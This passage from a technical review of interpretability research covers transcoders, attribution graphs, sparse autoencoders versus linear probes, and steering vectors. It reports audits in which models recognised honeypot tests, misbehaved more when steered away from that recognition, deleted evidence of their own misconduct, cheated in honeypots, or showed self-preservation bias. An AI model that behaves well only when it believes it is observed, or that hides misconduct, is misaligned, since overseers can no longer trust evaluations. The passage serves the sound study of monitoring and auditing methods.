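An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but does not show how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the MLP and trace how entries in one layer affect entries in the next.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

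*predicted MLP output at layer L = sum of the contributions from all active entries at layers 1 to L*

Without this, each layer would need its own entry to pass the same information along, and the diagrams would be much longer. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active entries.

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for every MLP and leaving attention unchanged. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because the team left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts does not fully explain it.

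To study one prompt, they therefore make a local version. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and hold both fixed. At each layer they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. The local version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

An attribution graph is a map of this local version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active entries, the errors and the possible next tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the effect of one entry on another is a simple multiplication:

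*edge from s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t*

The weight sums all the direct routes from what *s* writes to what *t* reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The weights of an entry's incoming edges add up to its score before the threshold. If an entry receives 1.0 from one earlier entry, 0.6 from another and 0.4 from an error node, its score is 2.0, and a fifth of that is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can show that an error affected the answer but not what caused the error.

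Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. A pruning step removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes remain, and a researcher groups and labels them by hand.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to entries that promote the word's first letter and then to entries that promote "DAG". "National" barely appeared. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mostly by directing the model's attention. The method holds attention fixed, so the graph includes what attention carried from one token to another, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

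The replacement model could also reach the same answer as the original through different steps. To check, the team changed the strength of dictionary entries inside the original model and found that the effects mostly matched the graph's predictions, with some deviations. A graph is therefore best treated as a set of hypotheses about how the model produced one answer to one prompt, and each hypothesis needs its own test.

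In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs on open models. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE entries and graphs.

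### Reconstruction and sparsity as a measure of progress

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers could not simply count how many an SAE had found. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". The field settled on two numbers. L0 is the average number of active entries per token. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

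*loss recovered = (loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss)*

Researchers counted a new variant as progress if it recovered more loss at the same L0. By this standard, SAEs improved quickly. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) found that gated SAEs needed about half as many active entries as the baseline for a similar reconstruction.

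Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because the metric's baseline sets the whole activation to zero, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. The 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but when Gao and colleagues put its reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

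A more basic problem is that an SAE can do well on both L0 and reconstruction error without finding anything meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary has a separate entry for every possible activation. It would rebuild each activation perfectly from a single entry, giving an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model organises information.

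Absorption is a realistic example of this. In the example with "short", the SAE became sparser without its reconstruction getting worse, but its entry for words starting with S detected them less reliably. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in the wider and sparser dictionaries.

Even real improvements in reconstruction and sparsity did not always make the entries easier to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 entries from gated and baseline SAEs without saying which were which. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gated ones scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference small enough to be chance. *SAEBench* (2025) introduced a set of tests meant to replace the two measures. It showed that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were much better at keeping concepts apart despite slightly worse reconstruction. Researchers comparing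 only reconstruction at a given sparsity would have passed them over. Gains on the two measures also did not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

Better measures have been hard to build. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the *SAEBench* tests and found that two should not be used at all. One trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether deleting the SAE entries linked to gender removes the bias. The other checks whether deleting the entries linked to one category leaves the others alone. When the tests deleted 500 entries at a time, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

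Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each, from different random starting points, to see which scores could distinguish them. Only seven of 34 scores did so reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The best of the other three came from a test that trains simple classifiers on a few SAE entries across 113 datasets. Reconstruction error was the steadiest score, which may partly explain why developers kept optimising it long after they knew it was the wrong target.

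## How sparse autoencoders fared against simpler methods

By early 2025, SAEs had improved steadily on reconstruction and sparsity, but few researchers had checked whether they beat older methods at anything useful. Checking this requires a downstream task, meaning a practical task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability, and a baseline to compare against. In most of these tests, the baseline was a linear probe.

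### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a much-cited test of SAEs in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tried them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They expected SAEs to help on these prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, including numbers that only happen to accompany harmful requests in the training data. A probe restricted to a few interpretable entries from an SAE's dictionary should have fewer chances to learn such coincidences.

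The training set had about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. A jailbreak is text, such as role-play instructions, meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The team also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

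AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on prompts of an unfamiliar kind.

The SAE probes did worse. A probe that used a single entry could not fit the training set. With about 20 entries, a probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

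The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which avoids having to choose a few entries. These probes had an AUC only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probes needed to generalise.

It is less clear why the entries themselves did so badly. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that the SAE failed to learn. The dictionary may also contain entries for misleading cues as well as real ones, in which case nothing would steer a sparse probe toward the real ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win. The baseline also scored 0.999, so SAEs had almost no room to improve on it.

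The team lowered the priority of its SAE research, citing its own and other groups' negative results. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but said they were not useless and that it would keep them as one of its tools.

### Four harder conditions

A fairer test for SAEs would use tasks on which ordinary probes struggle. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for this purpose in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Some were easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others were hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the results are not fully independent.

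To build an SAE probe, the researchers ran the training texts through the SAE and picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, to those entries. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations.

If researchers try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test set, they will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing methods without using the test results. For each task, they picked the baseline that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, chose again and recorded the new score. The difference between the two scores measures what SAE probes add to the existing methods. With plenty of balanced data,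 they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

They then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Average result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalance | One class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels were flipped | No meaningful gain |
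| Shift | Test texts differed in kind from training texts, on 8 tasks | Worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers could not use it to choose a probe. Instead, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

In one failure under shift, an entry that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English scored only 0.64 on French translations. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the entry was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", had looked right because nobody had checked it in other languages.

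Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think that a weak baseline may explain it. The Anthropic probes took each entry's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, while their own looked only at the last token. When they copied this approach on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading only the last token. They therefore gave it access to the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

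*score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + … + aₙ(v · hₙ)*

Here *hₜ* is the activation at token *t*, and *v* is a learned direction used to score it. The weights *aₜ* add up to 1 and are largest for tokens whose activations point along a second learned direction. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline.

In a post signed Subhash and Josh, the two lead researchers say they found promising results for SAEs several times during the project, but the advantage disappeared each time once they had worked hard on a baseline. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

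### SAEs with random parts

Both studies tested whether SAEs are useful, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they find real features. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, so the researchers made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

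In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others, as in language. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. In a simpler version with equally common features, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none. SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many of the right features they find, depending on their design.

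The TopK result may also be fragile, because recovery can depend heavily on how many entries TopK keeps per activation, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic study, with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues used a different check, similar to the comparison with random networks that critics of probing had proposed. They trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If the usual measures detect real features, these SAEs should score much worse than normal ones. In the main comparison, they scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for normal SAEs on how well descriptions predict when an entry is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing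 one fact while leaving related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

The strongest of these "random" baselines was partly trained. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit has a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the team froze the directions completely, the explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to around 0.6.

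Concept detection was hardly worse even then. At one sparsity setting, the completely frozen directions and the trained ones both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 entries, some will match almost any concept by chance, so one well-matched entry doesn't prove that an SAE has found a concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Interpretable entries and useful ones

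Many researchers assumed that an SAE with clearer entries would also give better control over a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) on 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. They scored interpretability by how well descriptions of entries predicted when the entries were active. To measure usefulness, they strengthened an entry while the model was writing. A language model then scored the text using AxBench's method, which rewards text that expresses the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

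They then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Ignoring ties, the measure they used is

*τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs*

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 over 4,005 pairs of SAEs, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of them. That is better than chance, but a poor basis for choosing an SAE. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

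The average may have included too many entries that have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues selected the entries that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, although the best average was still only 0.399 out of 2. Among these stronger entries, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An entry's description is based on when the entry is active, and strengthening the entry may not push the model towards the same concept. The study covers small models and automated scores, but it gives engineers good reason to choose steering entries by testing their effects instead of relying on their descriptions.

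### Discovering a concept and detecting one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Position* by pointing out that in the tests SAEs lost, researchers already knew which concept to look for. With a known concept and some labelled examples, a researcher can train a probe or ask a language model. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. But a researcher who doesn't yet know which concept matters can still use an SAE to find candidates.

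One study used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained the SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than several alternatives did, including prompting a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The SAE beat proper baselines here, but on a task about text rather than the inner workings of a model.

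In DeepMind's own project, the SAEs lost to a linear probe at detection but helped with discovery. While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well as the SAEs.

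Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE entry that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest, so SAEs aren't the only way to discover such cues. Their remaining advantages are speed, since Neuronpedia already describes many entries, and the ability to separate several cues at once. An ordinary probe combines everything into one score, and Subhash and Josh expect that it would hide a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

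Peng and colleagues add that discoveries are easier to check than detections. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly, without the SAE, and find out if the suggestion was unreliable. This check catches false suggestions but not concepts the SAE never suggested, and in the synthetic tests most SAEs missed nearly all the rare features. An SAE can therefore give an auditor leads, but finding nothing with one is poor evidence that a model has no hidden problems.

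The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the results well, but it may not always hold. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts too, and some sceptics answer that the important problems involve known concepts. The sceptics are right about a monitor that looks for one kind of harmful request. Smith and colleagues saw more promise for SAEs in open-ended work, such as audits and debugging puzzling behaviour.

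### Improved methods in 2026

Most of the SAEs in these tests dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the later ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training data instead of the SAE's design. They replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running each text through the model. Words that usually occur together then appear together less often, which should reduce absorption. On the eight shifted tasks that Kantamneni's team used, this raised the average AUC of SAE probes by 1.48% on a small Pythia model and 2.4% on Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the original activations still did better on both models.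 The team also reports gains on two *SAEBench* tests, but these deserve little weight because Chanin found both tests unfit for evaluating SAEs.

A more radical change did overtake the baseline, just. An SAE's encoder estimates the strengths of all the entries in one step. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, instead searched for the best strengths separately for each activation, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce almost the same loss that an SAE trains on. They learned the dictionary in a similar way, by alternating between improving the strengths and improving the directions. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracies were:

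| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate search for each activation | 95.79% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

The new method beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six, which shows that a learned dictionary can perform at least as well as a probe. But a gain of 0.17 percentage points over the probe would hardly justify the extra computation in a monitor, and the test used only familiar kinds of text.

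Theory also gives a reason to expect more from this kind of search. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are active at once, the search needs activations of roughly 920 numbers to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many models use about 4,000, which is enough for the search but not for the linear method. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. With up to 500 concepts, their method scored 0.92 and a linear probe scored 0.83. With thousands of concepts, their method fell behind the probe because it no longer learned the right directions. When given the true directions, the same search scored about 0.97 for every number of concepts they tested. When given an SAE's directions, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder. The main obstacle therefore seems to be learning the right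 directions, which nobody has yet managed at the scale of a language model.

### How far a negative result reaches

A single negative result covers one task, one baseline and one generation of SAEs. DeepMind's result is about harmful intent in one model, and the team wrote that no single failure should change anyone's mind very much. They were worried by the lack of successes elsewhere, because if SAEs were a large advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. Each well-designed test that SAEs lose strengthens this argument, and Kantamneni and colleagues provided evidence from more than a hundred tasks.

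The choice of baseline can reverse a result in either direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a positive study of SAE classifiers that compared them only with probes on the last token, the same weakness that had inflated the SAE win rate to 19.6%. They also describe a test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, in which a simple direction scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3. But the two methods were applied at different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the SAE. They warn that explaining such disagreements properly would require tests that use the same model, data and selection of entries.

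The 2026 results narrow the gap between SAEs and simpler methods, but they don't give people building monitors a reason to switch. Anyone who needs to detect a concept they can already label should start with a linear probe, and use an SAE only if it does better on their own data, including data unlike the training examples. Someone who already has a trained SAE can still use it to look for mistakes in the data before training the probe. The SAE failures do not show that models lack interpretable features, or that a better dictionary could not find them.

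## Steering a model by adding to its activations

Researchers use probes and SAEs mainly to read activations. In steering, they change the activations while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes. They usually add a direction, called a steering vector, at a chosen layer. A steering vector is much simpler to make than an SAE, and in the best-known safety audit to use steering, SAEs did no better than steering vectors.

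### Making a vector from contrasting prompts

A researcher writes two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest, then runs the model on both and saves the activations *h* at one layer, often at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v = mean(h given A) − mean(h given B)*

This is the same difference that some researchers use as a probe. To steer, they add a multiple of it to the activations at that layer while the model writes:

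*h becomes h + αv*

A positive α pushes the model towards A, and a negative α pushes it towards B. The weights stay the same, so leaving the vector out restores the original model.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two prompts that describe a test produce (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two ordinary conversations produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is *v* = (3, 1). With α = −1, an activation of (4, 2) becomes (1, 1), which is what the later layers would normally receive in an ordinary conversation.

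The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If the second number tracks formality and the test prompts are more formal, steering away from tests will also make the model less formal. Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, used an SAE to examine a vector that earlier researchers had made for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. They found that the vector also contained directions for blank spaces, which came from padding the prompts to the same length. Removing two of these directions made the vector work better.

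### Choosing the layer and the strength

No formula gives the best layer or strength, so researchers usually try several of each. Conmy and Nanda judged each strength by the share of continuations that contained words from a target list, such as words about weddings, and by how much worse the model predicted ordinary text with the vector added. Increasing α raised the share up to a point but made the predictions worse, so choosing a strength meant deciding how much worse prediction to accept.

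A very large α damages the text because it makes different tokens' activations point in nearly the same direction. Transformers rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so the layer responds mostly to the activation's direction. In the example, the two tokens' activations, (4, 2) and (1, 3), point 45 degrees apart. With α = −10, they become (−26, −8) and (−29, −7), which are less than 4 degrees apart. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both tokens, and the text becomes repetitive or meaningless.

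Steering at many layers can do similar damage. In pilot runs for *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering all 64 layers of a model produced incoherent text, so the main experiment steered only some of them. The steering strength at which output breaks down also varies between models, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) documents.

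### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, made-up scenarios in which a model could misbehave without apparent consequences. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model never took a misaligned action, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The model might therefore have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

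To check this, the auditors steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the second an AI having a conversation with a user. The other ten were entries from an SAE. The auditors applied each direction at every token, adjusted the strength by hand, and excluded garbled transcripts.

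| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering raised measured misalignment from 0% to 8–9% with the most effective direction on one test, but most directions gave between 0% and 5%. Summaries of the case often quote only the rise to 8%. These figures do not show how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even with the most effective direction, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering.

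In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct and never mentioned a test. The steered model deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model also did no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual, so steering may instead have made it think less carefully.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that what worked here was subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts. This somewhat understates how well the SAE entries did. All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and in a separate set of longer, automated audits, an entry labelled "fake or suspicious content" was one of two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Still, years of work on SAEs had not produced a direction clearly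 better than one made from a single pair of prompts.

Nanda's explanation is that the auditors already knew which concept they wanted. SAEs had also done worse than probes in that situation. A more specific reason may be that the labels of the ten entries covered neighbouring ideas such as fantasy, simulations and machine-generated text, while a pair of prompts could mention testing directly. The comparison is rough, however, because the auditors standardised the length of the SAE directions but not of the directions from prompt pairs.

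Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The company reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It adds that the model may detect misuse partly by recognising tests, in which case steering would also weaken a real safeguard.

The problem has since grown. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, which the steering experiments had tried to measure.

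### Prompts, fine-tuning and SAEs on AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark that measures how well different methods can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran it on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the benchmark combined the three scores as

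*overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't do well just by repeating the word "baseball".

| Method | What it changes | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions added to the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Small additions to the weights, trained on examples | 0.615 |
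| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained for steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along *v* | 0.239 |
| SAE entry | Activations, along the entry's direction | 0.165 |

Prompting easily outperformed the other methods. The simple vector steered better than the SAE but much worse than a direction trained specifically for steering. The simple vector was also among the best methods at detecting concepts, so a direction can detect a concept well but control it poorly. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes extreme cases in which adding a direction that detects a concept well makes the model express that concept less.

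The SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels. *Steering LLMs?* describes labelling entries by matching them to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and choosing a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAE steering scored close to LoRA. Prompting still scored higher, and the paper calls steering a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in products than in research.

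If prompting works so much better than steering, an auditor could tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that outputs a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, while steering vectors had less effect. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced the rate much less, possibly because a deployed model can still be tested.

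A prompt can also do the opposite and tell a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and these rates come from a single environment. But the test needs no access to the model's internals, so outside auditors could run it. A model may not believe the prompt, however, and steering avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged.

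### Persona vectors and reliability

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply the same arithmetic to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure starts from a written description of a trait and collects activations from responses that do and do not show it. The persona vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for those that do not. Engineers can subtract this vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident, or monitor the trait by measuring how far activations point along the vector. Researchers later made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions psychologists commonly use, and combined them to control several traits at once.

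Steering works much better for some properties than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.

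Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict success before steering. They used six models and 38 datasets, and measured steerability as how much the model's preference for the target answer rose with each unit of α. The best predictor was the ratio

*separation = |v|² / (spread of A + spread of B)*

where the spread of a set is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. In the earlier example, |v|² is 3² + 1² = 10 and each spread is 1, so the ratio is 5. If the activations in each set lay three times as far from their mean, each spread would be 9 and the ratio would fall to 0.56. Across models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

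*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. It measured the size of the difference without dividing by the spread, and it scored text that the model wrote freely. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering made the model's writing worse, so the two results may be compatible. A high ratio is therefore a reason to try a vector, but engineers still need to test it on the kind of text their tool will handle.

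### Whether steering changes more than words

The main objection to steering is that it may only make a model say or avoid certain words. A model steered away from "test" might stop writing that it is being tested but still behave as if it were. Many measures can't distinguish a change in wording from a change in behavior. *Angular Steering* (2025), for example, scores refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and notes that this does not assess whether the answer is harmful. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that steering vectors move models between groups of answers, not along concepts.

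Steering can affect what a model says about tests and what it does to different degrees. On Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on recognition it did not mention. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports nearly the opposite result. Steering a model towards treating prompts as real use clearly reduced its refusals, but the drop in how often it mentioned tests was small enough to be chance. The vector changed more than the model's wording, and counting mentions of tests would have missed most of its effect. The file deletion in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was also an action rather than a change in wording.

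Steering in both directions gives another check. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering one model towards recognising tests lowered its measured self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering it away from recognition barely changed the bias. The unsteered model showed signs of recognition in only 0.8% of its responses, so there may have been little to remove.

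Any large disturbance to a model's activations might change its behaviour, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a model's score for explaining with analogies at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Anthropic made a similar comparison using ten random SAE entries, which reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen directions did and caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

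Comparing against one random vector is not enough, however, because a random vector can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tried to steer stories towards or away from social events, and a random direction alone reduced such events by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The intended direction still had a much larger effect, raising them by 24 to 34 points compared with the random one.

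A random vector probably doesn't correspond to any concept, so comparing against one can't show whether a steering vector works because of the intended concept or a related one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a stricter, matched control, pairing similar concepts, such as Paris and Tokyo, to check that each vector promotes its own concept's words more than the other's. The paper also attributes an apparent trend in steering across model sizes to a combination of measurement choices, including looking only at the first token of the answer.

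Anthropic's random entries therefore leave open the explanation that the test-related vectors also contained something about ethical behaviour. The company thinks this is unlikely because its prompt pairs never mention good or bad conduct, but it could not rule it out. A matched control would use equally strong vectors for other properties of the same scenarios, such as formality or urgency. If those vectors caused just as many misaligned actions, recognising tests would no longer be a good explanation for the 8%.

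## Translating activations into words

The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could steer it away from recognising tests only because they already suspected that it recognised them. Auditors without such a suspicion need a method that translates activations into words. Three such methods appeared between December 2025 and July 2026: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Their results are much easier to read than a probe's score or a dictionary of SAE entries, but often hard to verify.

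### Activation oracles

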